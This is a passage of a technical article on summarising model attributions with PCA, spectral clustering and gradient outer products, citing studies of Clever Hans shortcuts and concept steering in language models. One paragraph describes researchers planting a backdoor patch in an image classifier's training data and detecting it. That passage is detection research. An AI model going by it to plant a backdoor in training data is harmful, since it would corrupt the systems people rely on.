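The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Four heatmaps that form two linked pairs, for instance, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10, and the jump after the second still indicates two groups. The analyst looks for such jumps, called eigengaps, and then inspects images from each group. (The study used a rescaled version of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

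Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image in one long vector. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent.

The neural network's heatmaps formed one connected group, as did the raw photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps formed four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, and two groups in which most of the attribution lay on a copyright tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and they came from the same online collection.

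Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, and its output changed to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output for the horse picture.

The preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) explains that the team had already found the tag by looking at heatmaps one by one, so SpRAy did not discover this shortcut. A better test of the method is a shortcut in the neural network that their manual inspection of all 20 classes had missed. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Large eigengaps for the aeroplane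 class drew attention to a group of images in which the network used this padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. Here the summary suggested something the researchers did not know and an intervention then supported it, whereas the kidney components neither suggested anything new nor were tested by an intervention.

The preprint also shows why a statistical association is a poor substitute for an intervention. Both classifiers detected a larger share of the horses in pictures that contained hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The neural network's attributions lay on the horse and rider, whom photographers tend to capture from the front in mid-jump.

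*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to a brain-scan classifier and averaged the heatmaps in each cluster to show where the attribution lay.

### What clustering can find and a projection can miss

PCA ranks directions by variance, and a small group adds little variance even if it is distinct. If a share q of the heatmaps lies at a distance d from the rest, the separation adds q(1 − q)d² to the variance along that direction. For 2 per cent of the heatmaps at a distance of 3, this is about 0.18. PCA would rank a direction along which ordinary heatmaps have a standard deviation of 1, and so a variance of 1, far higher. The small group might therefore not show up in the first two components.

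A graph of nearest neighbours depends on closeness instead. If the 2 per cent have nearly identical heatmaps, because the same tag is always in the same corner, they are one another's nearest neighbours and form a separate cluster. The difference matters less for common shortcuts. With a fifth of the images at the same distance, the contribution rises to 1.44, so the horse tag might have been visible in a PCA plot too.

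The shape of the groups also matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues did not explain their choice of spectral clustering, and suggests that it suits non-convex groups, meaning those with bends or hollows. In an extreme case, a hollow shell surrounds a solid core. Part of the shell then overlaps the core in every flat projection, but points in the core still have one another as neighbours.

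Clustering, however, provides no loadings, so someone has to look at the images to work out what a group has in common. It also imposes boundaries on gradual differences, such as the differences in risk in the kidney plot.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested how much the direction of largest variance reveals. They made two datasets by adding a small grey patch to some training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the first, they put the patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes. In the second, they put it on 10 per cent of all images and relabelled these as aeroplanes, which creates what security researchers call a backdoor. They trained a network on each dataset, ran PCA on its activations (the numbers its neurons produce) for images labelled "aeroplane", and scored each image by its squared distance from the average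 along the first component.

For the backdoor, the score perfectly separated images with the patch from those without it. For the ordinary aeroplanes, it did hardly better than guessing. A frog labelled as an aeroplane differs from the rest of its class in many ways, whereas an aeroplane with a patch differs only slightly. The experiment used activations rather than attributions, and only one component. The paper also does not report how much the network relied on the patch in images of real aeroplanes. If it hardly relied on the patch there, any method would have had little to detect.

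### Finding and removing artefacts

Anders and colleagues then tried SpRAy on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. For each digit in turn, they coloured about 20 per cent of its training images, trained a network, and tested it on validation images that all had that colour. Heatmaps for coloured and white examples separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For five of these six, colouring all the validation images cut the network's accuracy from at least 98 per cent to below 30 per cent.

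For the other digits, how clearly the heatmaps clustered did not always match how much the network relied on colour. The heatmaps for the digit 1 separated clearly, but colour caused comparatively few errors. The heatmaps for the digit 8 barely separated, yet the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

The team also extended SpRAy to ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are too many to inspect by hand. They scored and ranked the classes by the distance between clusters relative to the spread within them, then looked for artefacts in 103 classes. A very high score was a good sign of an artefact, but a low score did not rule one out. They found clusters of garbage truck pictures with a watermark, carton pictures with Chinese characters across them, and pictures of mannequin heads in the class "stole", a kind of shawl. People still had to judge which clusters reflected artefacts. In the class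 "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third, of men's bare upper bodies, looked like a shortcut.

To remove an artefact, the researchers pasted it into training images of other classes, so that it no longer indicated one class, and trained the network further. They then tested the network by pasting the artefact into every validation image. When the artefact was a jigsaw pattern, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network kept an accuracy of about 50 per cent. The characters on the cartons also lowered accuracy less after the correction.

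The garbage truck watermark formed a clear cluster and had high attributions in the heatmaps, but pasting it into other pictures unexpectedly hardly affected either network. Perhaps it influences the output only when a truck is also present. The test shows that the watermark alone is not enough to mislead the network, but does not show whether the network needs it to recognise some trucks.

Some artefacts, such as mannequin heads, vary too much to cut out and paste. For these, Anders and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with the artefact from those without it. At one intermediate layer, they added the mannequin direction to the activations for pictures from 100 classes. The average score of the correct class, on a scale where the top class gets 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Resetting the activations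 along the same direction restored the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. This recovery is expected, since resetting undoes the change that shifted the scores. The rise in the score for "stole" is more informative, because it shows that the network associates something in the direction with that class.

### Concept directions in language models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply a similar test to eigenvectors in language models. They want a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a programming language or a favourable opinion. They start with prompts labelled according to the concept, as few as 64 of them, and record the activations at each layer. For each layer they train a probe, a separate small model that predicts the label from the activations. If gᵢ is the gradient of the probe's output with respect to the activations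 for prompt i, the average gradient outer product over n prompts is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The concept direction is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which is also the first component of an uncentred PCA on a table with one gradient per row. Training feeds M back into the probe, so that differences along important directions count for more, and repeats this several times.

The eigenvector is computed from the probe's gradients, so it shows which changes in the activations affect the probe's prediction. The language model itself might make no use of those changes. To check, Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of the eigenvector to the activations at each layer while the model is writing, a technique called steering, and see whether the text changes.

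They tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, two small open models from 2024. In one experiment, they prompted the model to restate a Python program, and steering made it write the program in JavaScript instead. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the translations from 1 to 5. The researchers then ran 15 programs chosen at random from those with the top grade. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the other did too after they deleted an extra bracket.

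For comparison, they also steered with directions from other methods. The eigenvectors did best on the programs, followed by directions from linear and logistic regression. PCA produced no valid translations. It was applied to differences in activations between pairs of prompts, so its failure is little evidence about PCA on attributions, but it does show that a direction of large variance need not control the behaviour of interest. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

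The method also works with concepts that vary by degree. The researchers trained probes on Amazon appliance reviews, labelled with the customers' ratings from 1 to 5, and then asked the models to review 100 other items. Changing the size and sign of the added vector moved the average rating gradually from very negative to very positive, with moderate reviews in between.

A method that recognises a concept well may not steer a model well. On one benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, probes of this kind at the best single layer were 91.6 per cent accurate, slightly below logistic regression at 92.8 per cent. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that the two tasks can require different directions. Suppose two classes of text form long, parallel clouds of points. The direction that best separates them runs across the clouds, but turning a text of one class into its counterpart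 in the other may also require a large move along them. They consider it an open question why one direction so often works for both tasks.

Steering tests the direction itself, so it is a more direct check than any in the kidney or cancer studies. But the researchers choose the strength of the push for each concept and model, and a strong push may produce activations that ordinary prompts never would. The experiments show that moving activations along the direction is enough to change the text. To test whether the model relies on that direction without steering, researchers would need to remove it from the activations on ordinary prompts and check whether the behaviour disappears.

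## What the components equal when the model's formula is known

Experiments on trained networks can test components only indirectly, because nobody knows in advance what the right components would be. When a model's formula fits on one line, we can derive the components by hand and compare them with the formula. The derivations below for linear, keyword and product models are original, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Published results are cited by source.

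### Linear models

Take a linear model with weights w = (w₁, …, w_p):

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p

The linear model f(x) = wᵀx has gradient w at every input, so a table of its gradients repeats the same row n times. Centring subtracts the average row and leaves only zeros. Centred PCA therefore finds no components, although w describes the model completely. Without centring, PCA analyses the matrix wwᵀ, whose only direction with a non-zero eigenvalue is w, so it recovers the formula up to scale.

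With gradient × input, feature i gets the attribution wᵢxᵢ, so the spread of the data enters the table. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and D is the diagonal matrix with the weights on its diagonal, the covariance matrix of the attributions is

S = D Σ D

Each entry of S is wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ, so the components depend on the weights and the data only through these products. They therefore don't change with the features' units, but a feature that hardly varies in the data can have little influence on them even if its weight is large.

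Suppose w = (2, 1). The first feature, x₁, has mean 5 and variance 0.01. The second, x₂, is independent of x₁ and has mean 0 and variance 4. The attributions of x₁ then have mean 10 and variance 0.04, and those of x₂ have mean 0 and variance 4. The two features' attributions are uncorrelated, so each component consists of a single feature. Centred PCA puts x₂ first, with 4/4.04, or 99 per cent, of the variance. Uncentred PCA uses mean squares instead of variances. These are 100.04 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so x₁ comes first, with 96 per cent of the total.

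The two results measure different things. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by about 10, so the model relies on it in that sense. But x₁ explains almost none of the differences between predictions, because its value is nearly the same for everybody.

The uncentred result also depends on the baseline, the feature value treated as contributing nothing. Gradient × input uses a baseline of zero. With another baseline c, the attribution becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ). In the table below, the baseline of x₁ varies while that of x₂ stays at zero.

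| Baseline for x₁ | Mean attribution of x₁ | Share of x₁, uncentred | Share of x₁, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 96% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

SHAP values correspond to the last row. If the features are independent, revealing xᵢ changes the expected prediction of a linear model by wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), regardless of the order in which the features are revealed. Each column of SHAP values then has a mean of zero, at least over the data used to compute the feature means, so centring makes no difference.

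For a linear model, changing the baseline adds the same constant to every row, so it does not affect centred PCA. When the gradient varies between examples, shifting the baseline of feature i by cᵢ adds a different amount, −cᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, to that feature's attribution in each example. Dhaubhadel and colleagues subtracted an average embedding, which could therefore have changed their components as well as the individual scores.

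### What centring removes

For any attribution matrix with average row m, the matrix that uncentred PCA analyses is

S + mmᵀ

The first term describes how the rows differ, and the second describes what they have in common. In the loan example from the introduction, the average row was (5, 3) and the first centred component was (0.89, 0.45), with 80 per cent of the variance. Without centring, the first component becomes (0.86, 0.50), which is almost exactly the direction of the average row, (0.86, 0.51), and its share rises to 95 per cent.

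This happens whenever the average is large compared with the spread. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a sufficient condition. In the present notation, the cosine of the angle between m and the first uncentred component is at least c if

‖m‖² ≥ (λ_max − λ_min) / (1 − c²)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. In the loan example, the condition guarantees a cosine of 0.88, and the actual value is above 0.99. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) also proves a lower bound on the overlap between the average and the first uncentred eigenvector.

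Dividing the condition by the number of examples, n, leaves a comparison between the squared average and the variances, so more data from the same source will not make it much easier to meet. Kim and You suggest that the condition becomes easier to meet as n grows, which is misleading because the squared singular values in their version grow with n too.

An analyst may forget to centre the table, because programs often compute PCA by singular value decomposition, which does not subtract the average. Functions that compute a covariance matrix usually do. Kim and You examine a rule of thumb for uncentred PCA, which is to skip the first component, since it represents the average, and use the rest. The rule works in the example with w = (2, 1), where the second uncentred component is x₂. It fails in the loan example because the first centred component, which has 80 per cent of the variance, lies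 nearly along the average and is lost when that direction is skipped. The second uncentred component there is (0.50, −0.86), which is close to the second centred component.

### Large components that do not affect the output

When a method's attributions sum to the output minus a constant, one can calculate how much of the variance of the *output*, and not only of the attributions, each component accounts for. Let **1** be the vector of ones, so that adding up an attribution vector means multiplying it by **1**. If vₖ is component k and λₖ its eigenvalue, then

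Var(f) = **1**ᵀS**1** = Σₖ λₖ (**1** · vₖ)²

**1** · vₖ is the sum of the component's loadings. Dividing the component's contribution to the output's variance by Var(f) gives the squared correlation between the component's scores and the output. If the loadings sum to zero, the component contributes nothing to the output's variance, even if its eigenvalue is large.

In the loan example, the loadings of the first component sum to 1.34 and those of the second to −0.45. The formula gives 10 × 1.8 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 18.5, which equals the variance of the four attribution totals, 14, 2, 7 and 9. The first component explains 80 per cent of the attribution variance but 97 per cent of the output variance.

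The discrepancy can also go the other way. Suppose a model predicts a household's savings as income minus spending, so w = (1, −1). Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because richer households also spend more. The attributions are x₁ and −x₂, and their covariance matrix is

S = [ 1  −0.8 ; −0.8  1 ]

| Component | Loadings | Eigenvalue | Share of attribution variance | Share of output variance |
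|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.8 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.2 | 10% | 100% |

An example's score on the first component is proportional to income plus spending. It measures the size of the household's budget, which is uncorrelated with savings. The score on the second component is the output multiplied by a constant. An analyst who kept only the first component would retain 90 per cent of the attribution variance, but the summary would have no linear relation to the predictions. A related method, principal relevant component analysis, addresses this problem by choosing directions by their contribution to the output instead of by variance.

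The loadings correctly show that the model uses both features equally, but it would be a mistake to read the first component as a combination of inputs that drives the output.

The variance formula holds for SHAP values and for integrated gradients, which, as Ancona and colleagues describe, average the gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the input and multiply the result by the distance travelled. For gradient × input, it holds in linear models and in networks with rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero) and no additive bias terms. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, which makes the products sum to the output. LIME coefficients have no such guarantee. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, prove for a version of LIME on tabular data that the fitted local model generally differs from the true output even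 at the input it explains, and even when the original model is linear.

### One keyword per class

Consider a text classifier with three equally common classes, each with its own keyword. Every report contains only the keyword for its class. The attributions explain the score of the predicted class, and they are 3 for the keyword and zero for every other word. A third of the rows are (3, 0, 0), a third (0, 3, 0) and a third (0, 0, 3). The average row is (1, 1, 1), and the covariance matrix is

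S = [ 2  −1  −1 ; −1  2  −1 ; −1  −1  2 ]

Multiplying S by (1, 1, 1) gives zero, and multiplying it by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives three times that vector. PCA therefore finds two components, each with half the variance. In the plot, the three classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre.

If the strength of the keyword varies from report to report, each corner stretches into a ray. A row (s, 0, 0) is plotted 0.82s from the centre, and the rays for the three keywords are 120 degrees apart. With an average strength of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the two plotted components each account for about 48 per cent of the variance. A third component, with equal loadings on all three keywords, accounts for the remaining 5 per cent.

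This is enough to produce the rays in the cancer study. A network that weighs whole phrases could produce the same picture as a rule that looks up a single word, so the rays do not show how the model arrives at its attributions.

The loadings in this example are partly arbitrary because the two eigenvalues are equal, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane of the plot are equally good components. One valid choice is (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). The third keyword then has a loading of zero on the first component, although the model treats all three keywords alike. With k equally common classes and one keyword for each, there are k − 1 components with equal eigenvalues.

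The loadings of each component also sum to zero, so by the variance formula neither component explains any of the variation in the output. The output does not vary here, because with a fixed strength of 3 every report gets the same score for its predicted class. The components separate the reasons for the predictions, which cannot be seen from the outputs alone.

### A product and a sum with the same attributions

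The reasons that attributions give for a model's output may still be ambiguous. For the product f = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so gradient × input gives both features the attribution x₁x₂. The two columns are identical, so a single component, (0.71, 0.71), explains 100 per cent of the variance. The attributions sum to twice the output because gradient × input counts the interaction once for each feature.

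The additive model g = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 has no interaction, and its attributions are x₁² and x₂². If the two features are identical in the data, for instance because somebody recorded the same measurement twice, then x₁ = x₂ = t and each feature's attribution is t² in both models. The models then have the same outputs, gradients, attribution matrix and single component.

The two models nonetheless behave differently when only one feature changes. At x₁ = x₂ = 3, both outputs are 9. Setting x₂ to zero reduces f to 0 but g only to 4.5. No analysis of the attribution matrix can recover this difference, because the matrices are equal. SHAP values can also fail to distinguish the models. If t has a mean of zero and the method fills in unknown features from the whole dataset, both models give each feature half the difference between t² and its average.

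A component with equal loadings on two features may reflect an interaction in the model, a correlation in the data, or both. Telling these cases apart requires running the model on inputs in which the features differ.

### When LIME behaves like gradient × input

The formula S = DΣD also applies approximately to LIME on text. Suppose a model is linear in the words' numerical values. Switching a word off sets its value to zero, so the model's output is an exactly linear function of LIME's switches. Each switch's coefficient is the word's weight in the model times its value in the document, which is gradient × input.

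In practice the word values usually depend on one another. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, study models that use TF-IDF values. These grow with the number of times a word occurs in the document and shrink with the number of documents that contain it. The version in LIME's software rescales every document's vector to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that for a linear model with weights λⱼ,

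LIME coefficient of word j ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · (TF-IDF value of word j)

The constant comes from 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15, where 1.22 and 1.15 are the average factors by which a surviving word's value grows after random deletions. Because the constant is the same for every word, it scales every entry of the attribution matrix equally and leaves the components and their shares of the variance unchanged. For such models, PCA on LIME scores and PCA on gradient × input should therefore agree.

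The approximation assumes the document has many distinct words and no single word dominates its vector. It also assumes all perturbed copies count equally, whereas LIME by default gives more weight to those closer to the original. The researchers nevertheless found a very good match with the default settings in 100 runs on a document of 29 distinct words. They left out the step that keeps only K words, which would set small coefficients to zero and could change the components.

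The weighting of the copies can matter a good deal for other models. In one test, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). The number of perturbations is another limit, since the theorem guarantees stable coefficients only if it grows with up to the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This bound is a worst case, but it is consistent with the trouble Dhaubhadel and colleagues had with long reports.

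On tabular data, LIME sorts each feature's values into bins, usually four, and turns a feature's switch on when its perturbed value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative and is not multiplied by the input value. The constant of proportionality depends on the bandwidth and on where the value lies relative to its bin. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the model ignores, they obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 for the first two features and zero for the rest. Changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 made the coefficient of x₂ zero.

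The gradient of a linear model is the same for every example, so a centred table of gradients is all zeros and PCA finds no variance in it. A centred table of these LIME coefficients does vary, because examples lie at different places in their bins. Its components come entirely from the attribution method and the data, not from differences in how the model treats the examples.

Whether an attribution includes the input value as a factor depends on how the method perturbs the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies a LIME variant with continuous perturbations and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. For a linear model, both return multiples of the weights alone. For images, where LIME switches whole patches off, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that the coefficients approximate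 integrated gradients summed over each patch. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives integrated gradients as a linear fit to the model, using perturbed inputs between zero and the original. Two tables of LIME attributions can therefore have quite different components if their perturbations differ.

### Directions along which the output changes

The strongest theoretical support for reading components as facts about a model applies to gradients that are not multiplied by the input. The relevant matrix is the average gradient outer product, M, which Beaglehole and colleagues used to find concept directions. Here, M is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the model's own inputs.

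Engineers who study simulations call the space spanned by M's leading eigenvectors the active subspace. Because the gradients in M are not centred, M keeps the direction they share. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) mentions a variant that adds the outer product of the average gradient to M a second time, which gives the shared direction more weight.

Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, explain what the eigenvalues mean. For an eigenvector vₖ of length 1,

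λₖ = vₖᵀMvₖ = average of (vₖ · ∇f(x))²

The expression in brackets is the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along vₖ. The corresponding eigenvalue is the mean square of this derivative, so it is zero only if the output never changes along vₖ. The eigenvalues of an ordinary attribution matrix do not have this property.

In the savings model, the gradient is always (1, −1), so M gives the direction (0.71, −0.71). The first component of gradient × input had the same loadings, but they mean something different. In M, they describe income rising and spending falling by the same amount, which changes predicted savings fastest. The attribution loadings instead describe a higher attribution for income and a lower one for spending. Since the attribution of spending is −x₂, a lower attribution means higher spending, so income and spending rise by the same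 amount and predicted savings don't change.

M has a clear meaning, but it depends on the features' units. Changing a feature from metres to millimetres divides its partial derivative by 1,000. Constantine and Diaz therefore rescale every feature to run from −1 to 1 and treat the chosen ranges as part of the model's definition.

### From directions back to features

An eigenvector usually mixes several features. To rank the features themselves, Constantine and Diaz combine the first n eigenvectors into an activity score:

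αᵢ(n) = λ₁vᵢ₁² + λ₂vᵢ₂² + … + λₙvᵢₙ²

where vᵢₖ is the loading of feature i on eigenvector k. Squaring removes the signs, and the eigenvalues give more weight to the more important directions. If n includes all the eigenvectors, the score equals the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)², which one can compute without any PCA. With fewer eigenvectors it can only be smaller or equal.

Constantine and Diaz tested the activity scores on a formula for the cycle time of a piston with seven parameters. The scores from the first eigenvector alone ranked the piston's surface area first and the initial gas volume second, in agreement with two standard sensitivity measures. The third and fourth places differ, although Constantine and Diaz call the rankings consistent. The spring coefficient has a higher mean squared derivative than the piston's weight (0.0040 against 0.0032), but a lower activity score from one eigenvector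 (0.0007 against 0.0018), because most of the spring's effect lies along the other eigenvectors.

Dropping eigenvectors can remove a feature's entire score. For f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, both eigenvalues of M are 1/3, so any direction is an eigenvector. If a program happens to return the x₁ direction first, the scores from that eigenvector alone are 1/3 for x₁ and zero for x₂, although the formula is symmetric in the two features. Constantine and Diaz recommend dropping eigenvectors only where there is a clear gap between successive eigenvalues. A large gap also makes the leading directions easier to estimate from a sample.

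Activity scores do offer one guarantee that loadings in an attribution matrix lack. A feature's total Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that involves the feature, alone or through interactions. For independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, state the bound as

total Sobol' index of feature i ≤ [ αᵢ(n) + λₙ₊₁ ] / [ π² Var(f) ]

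If the score and the first omitted eigenvalue are both small relative to the output's variance, the feature cannot contribute much to that variance. The original theorem of Constantine and Diaz, for inputs between −1 and 1, has a constant 16 times too small, and even f = x₁ violates it. The version for inputs between 0 and 1 does not have this problem.

Yue and Ökten also propose replacing the derivatives with differences between the outputs at two separate values of a feature. In their experiments, the differences gave more stable rankings when the function was noisy, since noise can make a function's slope erratic without changing its overall trend. Without noise, the two methods gave comparable rankings.

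### Recovering the directions behind the data

So far the model's formula was given. A harder question is whether the components of a *fitted* model can reveal an unknown formula behind the data. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that they can for a class of functions called multi-index models. In such a model, the output depends on d features only through r weighted sums of them, with r much smaller than d:

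f(x) = h(Ux)

The rows of U contain the weights, and h can be any polynomial of limited degree. The gradient of f is Uᵀ∇h, a linear combination of the rows of U, so every gradient lies in their span. All the eigenvectors of M with non-zero eigenvalues lie in this span too.

This follows from the chain rule, but it requires the gradients of the true function. The theorem instead uses the gradients of a model fitted by kernel ridge regression, which predicts the output at a new point from its similarity to the training points. It assumes that the features are independent and take the values −1 and 1. With somewhat more than d^p training examples, the model learns only the part of the function up to degree p. If that part involves all r directions, the r leading eigenvectors of M still recover the whole space, even though the model's predictions remain poor.

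One of the test functions depends on a single weighted sum z through a linear term and a fourth-degree polynomial. With d features, accurate prediction requires on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million for d = 100. Because of the linear term, the direction can be estimated from slightly more than d examples, for instance d^1.5, or 1,000. These rates ignore constant factors. In simulations with 100 features, Zhu and colleagues found that the estimated direction became accurate while the prediction error was still relatively large. Feeding M back into the model and refitting it, as Beaglehole and colleagues do, improved both the direction and the predictions.

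The theorem requires that no single feature carry too much of the space, so it doesn't cover directions that involve only a handful of features, which are the ones an analyst would find easiest to explain. Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with about four features per direction, and they conclude that recovery works more widely than the theorem guarantees. The method recovers only the space as a whole, so individual eigenvectors may be any mixture of the underlying directions.

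The guarantee does not hold for gradient × input. If w = (2, 1) again, but the features are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, the matrix M gives the direction (2, 1). The gradient × input attributions are 2x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Their components are therefore the single features x₁ and x₂, with 80 and 20 per cent of the variance, and neither is the weighted sum that the model computes.

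A few leading eigenvectors may also be the wrong summary. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained kernel models to add two numbers modulo 61. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds of refitting, then jumped to 100 per cent. Over the same rounds, M gradually developed stripes of constant values along its diagonals. This pattern spreads over many eigenvectors, so a plot of the first two would miss most of it.

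Even a perfect estimate of M describes only the function from inputs to outputs. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks with different hidden neurons that compute the same function and therefore have the same M. A conjecture called the neural feature ansatz relates M to a network's weights. It holds that a trained layer with weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW ∝ Mˢ for some power s, with M computed from the layer's own inputs. Mallinar and colleagues found a high correlation between the two sides of this relation in networks trained on modular arithmetic. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a different relation for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

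### Globally weak, locally strong

M is an average over inputs, and an average can hide regions where the model behaves differently. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, demonstrate this with the function

f = exp(0.7x₁²x₂ + 0.3x₂)

where both features run from 0 to 1. Over the whole square, x₂ has a slightly higher activity score than x₁, by a ratio of 1 to 0.94. Zou and Lewis then divided the square into 10,000 small cells and computed the scores in each one. In 2,187 cells, mostly towards the corner where both features are large, x₁ ranked first. The derivatives explain why. At (1, 1), the output rises 1.4 times as fast with x₁ as with x₂. At (0.2, 0.2), it rises about six times as fast with x₂.

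Zou and Lewis's larger example is a model of a tumour with two competing types of cell, S and R. Its six parameters are a growth rate, a maximum population and a competition strength for each type, and its output is the total tumour volume over eight weeks. They divided the parameter space into 262,144 regions and found 306 of the 720 possible rankings of the parameters. The ranking for the whole space occurred in only 1,526 regions.

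Globally, the growth rate of type S ranked first and the competition parameter γ_R last. In one group of 5,734 regions, γ_R ranked third and the growth rate of type S last. Some of the variation between regions may be noise, because each regional score is based on ten sampled points. The growth rate of type S ranked first globally because it has an enormous effect on the tumour's size when both growth rates are very low, and the few regions where this happens dominate the average. When both rates are above 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two maximum populations matter most.

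## How the choice of matrix and PCA itself shape the picture

The derivations so far started from a given attribution matrix. But an analyst makes several decisions before running PCA, and each can change the components even when the model stays the same. PCA and noise also add patterns of their own. As before, examples without a named source are original.

### From scores to a matrix

A classifier has one output per class, so the analyst must first choose which one to explain. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and B's score is always the negative of A's. Half the reports contain a word that adds 3 to the score for A, and the other half a word that adds 3 to the score for B. If each attribution vector explains the predicted class, the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the only component is (0.71, −0.71). If every vector explains class A, the rows are (3, 0) and (0, −3), and the only component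 is (0.71, 0.71).

With class A fixed, the two words have loadings of the same sign although they push the output in opposite directions. Loadings show how attributions vary together, so an analyst has to look at the attributions themselves to find the direction of a word's effect. Fixing the class suits questions about that class, such as what separates squamous cell reports from all others. Dhaubhadel and colleagues wanted to survey the reasons behind every decision on the cancer reports, and the predicted class suits that purpose.

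Attributions can be computed for a raw score or a probability. In a two-class model, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the raw score (the log-odds) times p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. PCA on gradients of the probability therefore gives the most weight to examples on which the model is least certain.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect and can remove a feature from the PCA entirely. If a word's attribution is 2 in half of the reports and −2 in the rest, its variance is 4. But its absolute attribution is always 2, so centring turns the column into zeros. A word with an attribution of 4 in half of the reports and zero in the rest has a variance of 4 with or without absolute values.

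Adding up the scores of repeated words makes the values in the table depend on the length of the report. Suppose a word scores 1 point per occurrence and occurs once in half of the reports and nine times in the others. The variance of its summed scores is 16, but the variance of its average score per occurrence is zero. The sum is better if the output rises with each repetition. In the cancer network, each filter keeps only its strongest response, so most repetitions should have a gradient of zero, which limits the effect of length.

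Many analysts divide each column by its standard deviation before PCA, although attributions already share a unit. For gradient × input on a linear model, the correlation between two columns is

corr(wᵢxᵢ, wⱼxⱼ) = ± corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with a minus sign if the two weights have opposite signs. The sizes of the weights have disappeared. Models with weights (2, 1) and (2000, 1) get the same components, and apart from some signs these are the components of the standardised raw data.

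Column scaling also magnifies rare words. If a word occurs in only one of 1,000 reports, its attribution in that report lies about 32 standard deviations from the column's average, however small it is. The effect is milder in genetic data. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, notes that scaling usually changes little there but tends to increase the influence of rare variants.

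Dividing each *row* by its length keeps the relative sizes of a prediction's attributions but discards their overall strength, so (4, 2) and (0.04, 0.02) become the same row. The team interprets distance from the centre of the cancer plots as the amount of evidence, and that interpretation would no longer hold after this scaling.

Analysts often drop features with a small total attribution. Over 13,000 reports, a threshold of 100 would keep a word with an attribution of 0.01 in every report (a total of 130) and drop a word that adds 3 points in each of 20 reports (a total of 60). Dropping features also lowers the total variance, so the remaining components explain a larger percentage of it.

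### Three meanings of zero

Most entries in a matrix of text attributions are zero, for several reasons. The table below shows one word's attribution in three reports, with LIME set to keep ten words per report.

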